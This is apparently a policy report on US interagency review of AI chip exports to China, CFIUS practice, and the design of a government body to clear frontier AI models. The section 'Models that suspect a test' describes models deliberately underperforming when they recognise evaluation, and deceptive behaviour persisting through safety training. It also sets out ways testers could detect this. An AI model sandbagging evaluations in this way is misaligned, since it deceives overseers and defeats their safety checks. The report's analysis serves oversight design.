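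White House adviser David Sacks and others argued for the sales on the grounds that if Chinese companies could buy some American chips, Huawei and other Chinese chip makers would have less incentive to catch up. Critics in both parties feared that the chips would strengthen China's military. Choosing between these views is a President's job, but nobody had yet examined the individual buyers or worked out which conditions would keep the chips away from the military.

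BIS issued the matching rule on 13 January, and its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) linked the rule directly to the President's announcement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called the rule's switch to case-by-case review "a notable recalibration". Under this approach, an agency that wanted to refuse a sale now had to argue against it.

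By early February Commerce had finished its analysis, but State was pushing for tougher restrictions on how Chinese buyers could use the chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (Tanna and Mishra, 2026). Chinese customers held back their orders until they knew the terms. State had few ways to influence the result other than bargaining over conditions or taking its time, because any appeal would have ended with the President, who had already promised the sales.

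BIS granted the licences in the following months. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed how many chips BIS had approved, including some made by Nvidia's competitor AMD. The table combines those figures with press reports on deliveries.

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Chips that companies asked to ship to China, December 2025 to May 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
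| Chips approved in the same period | About 879,000 |
| Approved for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD | 272,000 |
| H200s that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained by November | About 10,000 |
| H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October | $2.4 billion |

The four named companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, and they account for 31% of the approved chips. Former official Chris McGuire said in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) that this raised doubts about whether Commerce had done any serious security review. Commerce replied that its January rule imposes significant additional security requirements. It also approved only about a quarter of the chips requested, though companies may have asked for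 more than they expected to get.

According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Kessler pressed staff to speed up the approvals. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* that two of the report's three sources said Kessler sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. If so, the Operating Committee offered the objectors less protection than its rules suggest. Its chair is supposed to weigh the facts independently, which is hard when the head of the bureau has already told staff to approve the exports.

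Few chips had arrived by the summer. Kessler told Congress in July that the quantity was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received chips in August, but each had to keep most of its US allowance outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Beijing was limiting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and that Nvidia's interim chief executive said in November that the company had stopped shipping the chips. Most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong were presumably still unsold, because $2.4 billion would come to only $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. The Chinese government did more to limit the trade than the American agencies that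 had spent months reviewing it.

### When a decision reaches the top and nothing happens

Escalation can also fail after the President has decided. White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce since the autumn of 2025 to act against Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer accused of diverting chips to China. Kessler heard repeated warnings at meetings of deputies and replied, "That's a decision for the secretary," according to *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). An official loses nothing by passing a case up like this, and without a deadline the case remains undecided.

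Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that Trump approved action against suspected diversions in May, in August and on 5 November 2026. On the last occasion, according to their six sources, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Trade Representative all favoured controls, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that they would start a trade war. Trump said, "Let's get it done." Outside the Oval Office, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back", but six days later nothing had happened. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick.

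Lutnick's worry about a trade war was reasonable for a commerce secretary to raise, but by this account the President had heard it and decided otherwise. Lutnick could still keep the company unrestricted by not acting, because Commerce carries out the decision. A majority of the End-User Review Committee can add a company to the Entity List. State, Defense and the Treasury would be a majority of five if the Treasury took part, though neither Axios report mentions a vote. As of July 2026, BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to research cited by S&P Global (2026).

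The dispute was more about one suspicious customer than about the whole trade. Later in November, Bessent said that Nvidia's exports to China needed no further restrictions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

An AI body could avoid this by treating the President's decision as unfinished until somebody writes it down, names the official responsible and sets a deadline. If that official misses it, a second official should have the legal power to sign the order. A cabinet secretary who still disagrees could ask the President to reconsider, but the decision would stand in the meantime.

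### What happens when the deadline passes

The default outcome determines which side can win by doing nothing. Existing procedures use three different defaults, sometimes within the same system.

| Default | Existing example | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as consent | An agency that misses its 30 days on an export licence has no objection | Those who want approval, at the expense of understaffed agencies |
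| Silence counts as refusal | An exporter can't ship until it has a licence | Opponents of the sale, and foreign competitors |
| The case goes up automatically | A CFIUS deadlock goes to the President | Whichever side expects the senior official to agree with it |

Treating silence as consent makes agencies work quickly, but it gives applicants a reason to answer questions slowly or send reviewers more documents than they can read. A bill that Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025 would apply a version of this default to Congress. It is modeled on the process for arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). The government would have to tell Congress about sales of AI chips to adversaries, and legislators would have 30 days to consider each one. Mast's committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January,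 Roll Call (2026) reported. An arms sale goes ahead unless both houses vote to stop it, and the President can veto their resolution, so the seller benefits whenever Congress is busy or divided.

When an agency's silence counts as refusal, the agency can stop a sale without justifying itself. The Wire China (2025) reported in September that licence approvals had stopped, leaving tens of thousands of applications undecided. Current and former officials said that export controls had become a lower priority than trade negotiations. Nobody had decided to refuse those applications, but the companies still could not make the sales until BIS acted.

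Automatic referral to the President seems the fairest of the three defaults because it keeps a case from lapsing without a decision. But it rewards an agency for refusing to compromise when the President sympathizes with it, as he did with the opponents of Nippon Steel's bid in 2024. It also needs a further default in case the President does not respond, since the President has no deadline for deciding on an export licence.

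The legal default can differ from the practical one. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer may release its model if the agencies say nothing. But a developer that fears retaliation, as OpenAI may have with GPT-5.6, will treat the agencies' silence as a refusal.

As a rough calculation, suppose a body misses its deadline on 100 models, 5 of which are dangerous. Treating a missed deadline as approval would release those 5, while treating it as refusal would hold back 95 safe ones. Refusal is the better default if releasing a dangerous model is more than 19 times as bad as holding back a safe one. But the models that divide a committee are probably riskier than average, and if 20 of the 100 were dangerous, refusal would be better at any ratio above 4. The case for refusal would be stronger still if it lasted only a few weeks, because holding back a safe model would then do less harm.

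For a hosted model, silence could reasonably count as consent, because the developer can withdraw the model if the agencies find a problem later. For published weights, an undecided case should go automatically to a senior official, and the developer should hold the weights back for a short, fixed period while that official decides. Congress would probably have to authorise that, since the present review is voluntary. Chip sales are already refused by default, and automatic referral after a set number of days would stop an opponent from blocking a sale by delaying the decision. In all three cases, the clock should pause only while the applicant is answering reviewers' questions, which reviewers should have to send together.

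### Three clocks

The government has used very different amounts of time for decisions about AI.

| | Fully disputed export licence | Covered model before release | Anthropic's models, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About 90 days, plus pauses | Up to 30 days | About a day |
| What starts the clock | BIS registers an application | The developer gives the government access | Amazon calls officials |
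| Who takes part | Four departments with fixed roles | Several agencies, with no known rule for disagreements | Whoever joins the calls |
| How it ends | The President decides, with no deadline | The developer may release the model | Commerce sends a letter with no expiry date |

The 90-day procedure allows time for three committees and a final appeal, but it would be too slow for reviewing a model before release. The Operating Committee's decision can come as late as day 53, more than three weeks after the government's access to a covered model ends.

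Thirty days is enough only if disputes move much faster than they do in licensing. If testing takes 20 days, 10 remain for the steps that take up to 51 days in licensing, from the Operating Committee's meeting to the last appeal. At the same proportions, the first committee would have about three days, each appeal one day, and each higher committee two. Cabinet secretaries can't reliably meet at two days' notice, so the body should skip the cabinet level and send disputes from the working committee to the deputy secretaries, then to the President. Members could also start debating policy questions while the tests are still running.

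The one-day decision in June involved no escalation. Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive on President Trump's instructions, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Because the President was involved from the start, neither the company nor an agency with doubts could appeal to anyone higher. A day is long enough to repeat a simple test and hear from the developer by phone, but too short to weigh how a worldwide shutdown affects hospitals or allies. An emergency decision should therefore cover only the next few days, and the body should take more time to decide what happens after that.

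### A fast track, a duty officer and orders that lapse

Most cases should be settled well before these deadlines. A fast track could let the testing office clear an update to a model that the agencies have already reviewed, unless a member objects within a few days. CFIUS does something similar with its short declarations. An update should qualify only if neither the model's dangerous abilities nor its safeguards have changed, since a developer can give a much stronger model a very similar name.

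The escalation path needs an emergency contact. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called a meeting of top White House officials after the companies' warnings about Fable 5, according to The Decoder. The response was quick because large companies know whom to call, but a university researcher who found the same problem outside working hours might not.

A standing duty officer would take such reports at any hour and alert a counterpart in each member agency. The counterparts need security clearances and the authority to speak for their departments, or they will spend the first hours looking for someone with that authority. The duty officer would start the clock on the deadlines, record any objections and order the first tests. An official told Axios that the government had run its own tests in June. The duty officer should also have testers try the reported technique on competing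 models, to learn whether restricting one company would make anyone safer.

The chair, not the duty officer, should have the power to take a model offline, and only for a limited time. A useful precedent is the temporary restraining order, which an American federal judge can issue without hearing the other side. It expires after 14 days at most, and the judge can normally extend it only once, for the same period and for good reason. The June controls had no end date and stayed in force until the 30th, according to Digital Policy Alert. A 14-day order would have expired on 26 June, the day Commerce issued its first exemptions. The government would have had to decide by then whether the remaining restrictions, including all of those on Fable 5, were still justified.

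An AI body might let the chair restrict a model for three days and let a majority extend the restriction to 14 days. A further extension should require new evidence and a more senior signature; otherwise members will renew the order out of habit. The rule that four of five members must agree to lift a restriction should apply only after a full review. If it also applied to emergency orders, one hasty decision could bind the body for months.

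An order could lapse while the model is still unsafe, and a developer could bring this about by cooperating slowly until it expires. To prevent this, the body could send any order its members can't agree on to the deputy secretaries two days before it expires, and a developer's failure to hand over test results could count as grounds for an extension.

A temporary order achieves very little once a developer has published a model's weights. Developers would therefore have to notify the duty officer long enough before publication for the agencies to run their tests and settle at least one appeal.

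## Getting the facts to every member

A committee with two days to settle an appeal needs the relevant documents at the start. Members may lack facts because the company told the government too little, because one agency kept what it knows from the others, or because an agency's cleared staff know more than the official who casts its vote. CFIUS and the licensing system have tried remedies for all three problems, with mixed results.

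### What companies know and the government doesn't

A voluntary filing system tends to miss the deals that most need review, because companies with something to hide have more to lose by filing. Heifetz and Grotto estimate that more than 10,000 deals a year fall within CFIUS's jurisdiction, of which the committee reviews 300 to 500. Most of the rest are presumably harmless, but the government knows little about them.

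Congress requires filings for some deals, and CFIUS looks for unfiled deals through tips, intelligence reports, commercial databases and referrals from its members. In 2025 CFIUS looked closely at 90 of the thousands of possible unfiled deals it had identified. It formally determined in two cases that companies had failed to make a required filing. There may be so few such findings because companies usually comply, or because CFIUS seldom catches those that don't.

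A company can also lie in its filing. In 2024 CFIUS imposed a $1.25 million penalty for five material misstatements, including forged documents and signatures. The foreign buyer had misled the committee about where its money came from. The penalty was the maximum at the time, $250,000 per misstatement, which is small compared with the value of many deals. CFIUS also rejected the filing, and the companies abandoned the deal, which was probably the heavier punishment. CFIUS has since raised its maximum penalties.

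Export licensing relies more on checks of foreign buyers, either before BIS grants a licence or after the goods arrive. In 2023, BIS carried out 1,509 checks and processed almost 38,000 licence applications, according to GAO. A Senate report cited by Tom's Hardware counted only 11 export control officers worldwide. The Commerce Department's inspector general reported that checks after shipment cover less than 1% of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong (Commerce OIG, 2026). The inspector general also found that BIS was not effectively monitoring some of these checks, according to a law firm summary, Parker Poe's *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (2026). A separate audit, Commerce OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), concluded that BIS needed a stronger process for catching restricted shipments to Russia and Belarus.

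If officers picked 1% of shipments at random, a buyer who diverted ten shipments would have less than a 10% chance of having any of them checked. Officers presumably focus on suspicious buyers, which makes detection more likely, but a buyer can still move the chips after the visit.

Executive Order 14409 lets developers choose whether to take part in the review of frontier models, which weakens the review. Knowingly lying to federal officials about something material is already a crime, but a developer that volunteers only its good results may not have lied. A stronger rule would require developers to answer a fixed list of questions and correct their answers when later tests change them. Congress would probably have to impose it.

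### What one agency keeps from the others

BIS processes licence applications in an unclassified computer system and sends them to the other departments through a classified one. It stores its reports on the trustworthiness of foreign buyers on a separate classified website. Officials told GAO that only a limited number of people at Defense and Energy can open that site, and that getting access for more takes time. Energy's reviewers don't always know that a report on a buyer exists, so they may not look for it.

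Reviewers have at times got around this by recommending that a licence be denied simply to start the formal dispute process, in which BIS shares more information with everyone. This wastes time and makes disagreement harder to interpret, because some objections that reach the Operating Committee are really requests for documents. A chair who sees many of these may start to discount genuine objections.

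Agencies can lose track of decisions too. BIS removed agreed licence conditions without consulting the other departments, and Defense's staff discovered the changes only when they looked up old licences as precedents for new ones. Defense identified seven such licences, and BIS acknowledged five.

GAO recommended in June 2025 that Commerce give reviewers access to all relevant information. Commerce agreed but told GAO in December that it planned no further response, and the recommendation is still open. The problem is not new. Commerce OIG's *Bureau of Industry and Security* page lists a July 2016 audit called "Full Transition to the Nation's Single Export Licensing System Is Uncertain".

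Moving a responsibility between departments can reopen an information gap that they had already closed. In 1994, GAO found that State and Commerce did little to share their watchlists of suspicious buyers, and the two departments later began sharing them. In 2019, when the government planned to move control of some firearms exports from State to Commerce, GAO recommended that the departments work out how to share State's internal list.

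CFIUS has a simpler arrangement, in which the Treasury, as chair, circulates information about each deal to the other members, according to GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024). The Director of National Intelligence's threat analysis also gives members a common starting point, and they now share a computer system for enforcement cases. In 2025 the Treasury set up an office of scientists and engineers to study investments. This makes the committee less dependent on companies for information, but the office works for the Treasury, so the other members benefit only if they see its analysis.

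These arrangements can't help with information that never reaches the committee. The Agriculture Department collects reports of foreign farmland purchases, some near military bases. GAO's *Foreign Investments in U.S. Agricultural Land* (2024) found that the department gathered this information on paper forms and published selected data once a year, while the Defense Department wanted more detail more often. The Agriculture Department had also counted the largest Chinese-linked holding twice. In 2025 it agreed to share certain filings with the Treasury, but by July 2026 it had not signed an agreement with the Defense Department.

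### What staff know and voters don't

An agency may have evidence that its voting official hasn't read. A deputy secretary normally has a high security clearance, but some programmes restrict access to named people. A busy official will also often read a one-page summary instead of the test results. Whoever wrote the summary then has a lot of influence over the decision but doesn't have to defend it. This can make the body too lax or too strict, depending on which risks the staff think are worth mentioning.

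CFIUS puts its analysis in writing and requires senior officials to certify clearances, which gives those officials a reason to ask what the summary is based on. In licensing, BIS emails classified material to reviewers before they meet to discuss a disputed case. Even with access to intelligence, an agency may not use it well. GAO's 1994 audit found that Commerce had not made the most effective use of intelligence in its own licensing decisions.

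### Why biased advice loses detail

Agencies can share information without being candid. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied an adviser who knows something that a decision-maker doesn't. The two want somewhat different outcomes, and the decision-maker can't check what the adviser says.

Suppose the NSA privately rates a model's danger from 0 to 100, with every rating equally likely. Suppose also that the committee wants restrictions that match the rating, while the NSA always wants them 10 points tighter. The NSA can't credibly report a 52, because if the committee believed exact numbers, the NSA would report 62 instead. It can credibly convey only whether the rating is above or below 30.

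If b is the difference between what the two sides want, as a fraction of the scale, the adviser can convey at most N grades, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

| Difference in preferences | Most grades the adviser can convey |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1, which tells the committee nothing |

This supports having an intelligence body with no vote or policy role write the threat analysis, since it has less reason to slant its advice. It also supports sharing raw results, because the theory applies to claims that nobody can check. An agency's bias matters much less if it hands over test records that another agency can reproduce. Real agencies are probably somewhat more candid than the theory predicts, because they deal with each other repeatedly and a reputation for exaggeration would hurt them.

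### Why rival agencies may find more

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) explains why two partisan investigators can sometimes uncover more evidence than a single neutral one. Suppose a committee blocks a model if it has only evidence of danger, fully releases it if it has only evidence of benefits, and allows a limited preview if it has both or neither.

The committee can reward investigators only according to its decision, and each search has a 50% chance of finding evidence. A neutral investigator who looks only for danger changes the outcome half the time. One who also looks for benefits still changes it only half the time, because finding both kinds of evidence, or neither, leaves the outcome the same. The second search therefore brings no extra reward. If the committee instead gives each search to a different agency, each agency gets its preferred outcome 25% of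 the time, when it finds evidence and the other doesn't. An agency that doesn't search never gets its preferred outcome, so both have a reason to look.

A committee could therefore ask CISA to look for dangers to civilian networks and Commerce to look for the benefits of release. This works only if both agencies can do the job, which is doubtful for CISA after its staff cuts. Members may also fail to examine a danger that none of them has a mission to prevent, which is another reason to include a health agency when a model might help someone make a biological weapon.

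A committee has less reason to rely on advocates if it can reward careful work directly. For example, it could plant known flaws in test software and count how many a neutral tester finds using the model. An AI body could have a neutral office measure what a model can do, then let agencies with different missions look for what the office missed and argue about what the results mean.

### What the government can test

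Government testers can measure what a model does when asked to find a software flaw or explain a step in making a chemical weapon. According to Mehta, CAISI has concentrated on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks since 2025. The NSA can add classified knowledge of how foreign attackers work. But unless the developer provides the records, neither CAISI nor the NSA can easily learn what was in the training data, how earlier versions failed, or what thousands of customers are doing with the model. Companies also often use their most capable versions internally before releasing them.

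Outside testers, including national AI safety institutes, often get less access than a company's own staff. Mehta would therefore weight each hour of testing by the tester's independence and access. An hour with full access to a model's internals counts as 1, an hour with permission to retrain it as 0.7, and an hour with only the public interface as 0.2. On this scale, 1,000 hours of independent testing through the public interface count the same as 200 hours with full access. The weights are only illustrative, but committee members should ask what access the testers had before they are reassured by a large number of hours.

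Classified benchmarks create a further problem for members without access. Officials who learn only that a model is "covered" can't tell whether it barely crossed the threshold or far exceeded it, or whether better safeguards would reduce the risk enough. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the White House would not disclose who had seen its review framework. Outsiders can't tell whether it briefed every agency privately.

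The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and experienced staff, and don't depend on developers for money. But several work closely with the agencies that designed the test, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. The centres would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers, so the interagency body should choose the assessor itself.

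### Models that suspect a test

A test is useful only if the model behaves the same way in ordinary use, and some models can deliberately underperform when they recognise that they are being evaluated. Further training may not fix this because, according to Mehta, experiments have shown that deceptive behaviour can persist through standard safety training in some models.

Government testers could look for hidden ability by giving a model the same task once as an obvious test and once as ordinary work. If the model does much worse on the obvious test, members should not treat its low score as evidence that it lacks the ability. The comparison would miss a model that recognised both versions as tests.

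Agencies could learn little from a test if dangerous models hide their abilities. Suppose again that 5% of models are dangerous, and that a test flags 70% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. A model that passes then has a 1.9% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models hide their abilities half the time, the test flags only 35% of them, and a model that passes has a 4.1% chance of being dangerous, close to the 5% chance before the test. Giving the same results to five agencies would not help, so the second tester should use different methods.

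### Evidence from a rival or a business partner

Competitors and partners have the skill to find problems that officials miss, and sometimes a strong motive to look. But they choose what to report. Amazon, whose warning led to the June shutdown, had invested in Anthropic and also develops its own models, so restrictions could both hurt and help it.

The committee should judge such a report mainly by whether others can reproduce it. Suppose a rival would report a serious flaw in 90% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones. Its report would raise the chance that the model is dangerous only from 5% to about 7%. If an independent test with the accuracy assumed above also flagged the model, the chance would rise to about 22%. Whoever submits a report should disclose any financial interest and provide the full method, including failed attempts. Testers who try the method on competing models should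 include the rival's own.

### Four rights for every member

Members should share an evidence file, which the body opens as soon as it receives a model or an urgent warning. The file would contain at least the following.

| Evidence | Who supplies it | What it lets members judge |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's tests, including failures | Developer | Whether other testers get the same results |
| Government tests, with scores and error rates | CAISI and the NSA | How far the model is from the threshold |
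| Threat assessment | Director of National Intelligence | What foreign groups could do, and what remains unknown |
| Outside reports, with the sender's interests | Duty officer | How much weight to give the sender |
| Objections, conditions and later changes | Every member | Whether the final decision matches what they agreed |

Wider access makes a leak more likely, a serious objection when the file describes how to defeat a model's safeguards. Each agency could name two cleared readers, and the system could log what they open. The testers could keep the working attack instructions and show the readers a description and the results. An agency's own reader, not the agency that ran the test, should brief its voting official. If a member can't legally see an item, the Director of National Intelligence's office could certify that the summary given to that member is fair.

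An agency's time to respond should start only when its reviewers can open the file. In licensing, silence counts as having no objection, so a reviewer without the documents must either let the case through or object with little information. Waiting until reviewers have access would give the agency that holds the evidence a reason to share it. The access log would show if another agency was falsely claiming that it couldn't open the file.

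The charter should also require each agency to share evidence that weakens its own position. American prosecutors have had a similar duty to defendants since the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland*. Commerce would have to share a worrying test result even if it favoured release, and the NSA would have to share evidence that a rival's model was just as dangerous. One business day is a reasonable deadline for most findings. Violations are hard to detect, so auditors should compare a sample of files with the agencies' internal records. If a developer hid a finding, the body should be able to reopen the clearance, as CFIUS can after a material misstatement.

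Any member should be able to ask once per case for a second tester, which would work in parallel with the first. In a 30-day review, both would have to finish by about day 20 to leave time for disputes. The second tester should not see the first one's conclusions until it has recorded its own.

If important evidence arrives near the deadline, members should get two more business days to respond to it. In an emergency they may get only a few hours, but they should be able to add objections before anyone extends the order. Separate rules should cover which evidence the developer may see and answer, because some of it will come from intelligence sources.

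## Guarding against capture

Members who have all read the same file can still make decisions that mainly serve a company, one department or the White House. Such capture is hard to prove from a single case. A committee that approves a chip sale may have given in to the seller's lobbyists, or it may have honestly believed that the buyer could get similar chips elsewhere. The useful evidence comes mostly from patterns across cases and from records of how officials reached each decision.

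### Telling capture from disagreement

| Who benefits | Evidence of capture | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A company or industry | Similar applicants get different results depending on whom they can reach; officials change their minds after a private meeting that produced no new facts | The company knew something relevant and told them |
| One member agency | It prevails even on subjects that others know better, because it controls the agenda or the files | The law gives it the decision, or it has the better arguments |
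| The White House | Somebody fixes the result before the review; the President's friends and critics get different treatment | An elected President has changed the policy |

Political capture is the hardest kind to identify because voters elect presidents partly to change policy. A lawful policy change is usually in writing, applies to every applicant in the same position, and leaves reviewers free to find that a particular case fails the new standard.

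On paper, the January 2026 rule on H200 chips was a change of this kind, because BIS published the criteria. The evidence of political capture concerns how the rule was then applied. The Information reported that the head of BIS pressed staff to approve sales over other departments' objections. If that is true, the reviewers were not free to apply the criteria.

The pause in additions to the Entity List is more troubling because no comparable rule supported it. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that BIS had added companies every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. At that pace, BIS would have made about seven rounds of additions in the first eight months of the pause. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) pointed out in a July letter that companies evade controls through shell companies, so the list needs constant updates. A pause therefore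 loosens the controls a little every month. The President may lawfully decide that trade talks with China matter more, but other departments and Congress should then be able to read that decision. Staff losses or reluctance at Commerce could also explain the pause. An investigator could start by checking whether other members had proposed companies for the list and what happened to their proposals.

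A case at CFIUS shows how little outsiders can infer from a sequence of events. According to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, FastWave, a Minnesota start-up, wanted to remove a Chinese investor, Grand Pharmaceutical, and asked CFIUS to review Grand's investment. A lobbying firm that the newspaper linked to Donald Trump Jr. helped Grand's lawyer get a meeting with the committee's head in early January. The lawyer argued that the dispute was commercial and had no bearing on national security. At the end of the month, CFIUS rejected FastWave's filing for reasons unrelated to security.

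This looks like a company buying access and getting what it wanted, but the outcome would have been the same if CFIUS had correctly refused to let a start-up use a security review in a business dispute. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need to know whether FastWave could get a similar meeting and whether CFIUS had rejected similar filings when the investor had no lobbyist.

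### Does Commerce favour exporters?

Michael McCaul's December 2023 review of BIS (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024) contains the fullest version of this charge. It argues that BIS can't put security first while it sits in a department that exists partly to increase exports. Many current and former officers told the committee's staff the same thing. McCaul's staff wrote the review to support new restrictions on China, and many of its sources are anonymous, but it contains official dispute figures that are hard to find elsewhere.

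| Operating Committee, fiscal year | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases received | 336 | 326 | 380 |
| Decisions without consensus | 112 | 121 | 179 |
| Approvals among those decisions | 66 | 66 | 123 |
| Denials among those decisions | 46 | 48 | 47 |
| Decisions against the majority of agencies | 18 | 19 | 23 |
| Appeals to ACEP | 17 | 26 | 18 |

Over the three years, the chair went against the majority 60 times, which is 15% of the 412 decisions made without consensus and 6% of the 1,042 cases the committee received. The review suggests that Commerce may be abusing its position, but it doesn't report how many of the 60 decisions were approvals, so the count can't show a bias toward exporters.

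The change in 2019 is more suggestive. Decisions without consensus rose by 58 and export approvals among them rose by 57, while denials hardly changed. The chair may have been lenient, or other agencies may have begun objecting to sales that the rules still allowed.

These figures only partly support Mi-Yong Kim's defence of the process. Writing for Bass, Berry & Sims in 2021, Kim said the vast majority of the chair's recent decisions matched unanimous recommendations. If the committee decided every case it received, the agencies reached consensus in about 60% of them over the three years and in 53% in 2019. Kim may have had later cases in mind. The figures do support the weaker claim that the chair seldom overruled a majority.

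The House review makes a stronger case about decisions that the other agencies never vote on. BIS decides whether an item needs a licence. It must ask certain agencies for advice, but officials told the staff that it routinely ignored that advice, and the agencies cannot appeal. In 2020, nearly 98% of the control-list items exported to China went without a licence. The review also says that only the chair of the End-User Review Committee, a Commerce official, can bring a proposed Entity List addition to a vote. If so, Commerce can keep a company off the list by not calling a vote, even though adding it takes only a majority.

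### Licences for Huawei and SMIC

The most quoted figures are from November 2020 to April 2021, when BIS approved licences worth $60 billion for suppliers to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm, and $40 billion for suppliers to SMIC, the Chinese chip maker. Both companies are on the Entity List. In the first three months of 2022, BIS approved more than $23 billion for Chinese companies on the list and denied only 8% of applications. These figures look damning because applications to supply listed companies are supposed to face a presumption of denial.

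BIS approved 113 of 169 applications (67%) to export to Huawei, according to Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*. It formally denied only two but returned another 48 without action, Export Compliance Daily (2021) reported. An exporter whose application is returned without action still can't ship, so the denial rate of about 1% greatly understates how often exporters failed to get a licence. For comparison, BIS approved 85% of all applications in fiscal 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026).

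Even the 67% approval rate may be a poor measure of how strict BIS was, because companies choose what to apply for. Foley Hoag noted that applicants presumably asked about items they were confident posed no security problem. Suppose exporters have 300 possible sales, of which BIS would approve 100. If they apply for all 300, the approval rate is 33%. If they leave out 150 that BIS would reject, the rate rises to 67% with no change in BIS's standard.

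The dollar amounts are misleading too. BIS stressed that approved goods are not always shipped, and the House review itself puts all licensed exports of controlled items to China in 2021 at just $1.5 billion. The figures don't cover the same goods, since suppliers also needed licences to sell Huawei many ordinary or foreign-made products. Still, the gap suggests companies may ship far less than their licences allow.

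Written policy also explains many of the approvals. For Huawei, the presumption of denial covered only items that could support 5G networks. For SMIC, it originally covered only items needed exclusively for the most advanced chips, those at or below 10 nanometres. Officials who approved older technology were following the rule. Critics can reasonably call the rule too weak, but these approvals don't show that Commerce ignored it. In a statement quoted by BNN Bloomberg, BIS also said that the figures risked misrepresenting decisions in which Defense, Energy and State had taken part.

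Neither the statute nor the regulations define a "presumption of denial", which leaves room for honest disagreement. Such disagreement does not always set Commerce against Defense. In one case in the House review, both wanted to approve an export to a company listed for its part in repression in Xinjiang, because the product had nothing to do with the reason for the listing. State was worried about the sale, but BIS approved it.

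The newer figures are also evidence against a fixed bias towards exporters at Commerce. BIS granted almost no new licences for listed companies in the last nine months of 2025, yet by May 2026 it had approved about 879,000 AI chips for China. A department that always favoured exporters would not have tightened one kind of licence and loosened another within a few months. The White House's priorities seem to explain this better than Commerce's mission does.

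Better evidence may come from the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), which requires yearly reports on licence applications for listed companies in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The first report was due in August 2026. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), the reports must include the applicant, the recipient, a description of the item, its value and whether BIS approved the sale. With several years of these reports, congressional staff could compare similar applications from companies with and without political connections.

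### The opposite charge

Security agencies have their own incentive to be too cautious. If Defense approves a dangerous sale, its leaders may have to explain that to Congress, but if it blocks a harmless one, only the exporter loses revenue. Defense can therefore treat remote risks as matters of national security at no loss to itself.

The House review makes much the same argument. It recommends refusing all exports to China of items controlled for national security, and argues that losing the whole $1.5 billion of controlled trade would hardly affect a $23 trillion economy. That is true for the economy as a whole, but a few companies would bear nearly all the loss, and some of them fund research with that income. This reasoning would also justify refusing almost any sale, since few are large enough to affect the economy.

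Companies say they are already losing business. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, surveyed 31 firms in July 2026. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports that 66% had waited at least three months for a licence and 31% had waited one to two years. Some 36% had lost at least tens of millions of dollars through delays, and 82% said foreign suppliers offered comparable products.

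The survey is small, some of its results rest on about 20 answers, and firms with complaints had the most reason to reply. Exporters also benefit from saying that a buyer can easily replace their product. But only 30% of respondents said that BIS largely or moderately followed its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47% for the other export control agencies. This fits poorly with the view that Commerce serves exporters, since they would presumably rate an agency they had captured more highly.

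An agency might refuse a buyer out of honest caution or by stretching the term "national security", so its reasons matter more than its vote. If the concern is real, the agency should be able to name the harm, explain how this buyer could cause it, and say whether a refusal would prevent it. It should also apply the same reasoning to a similar company from an allied country, unless it can identify a relevant difference.

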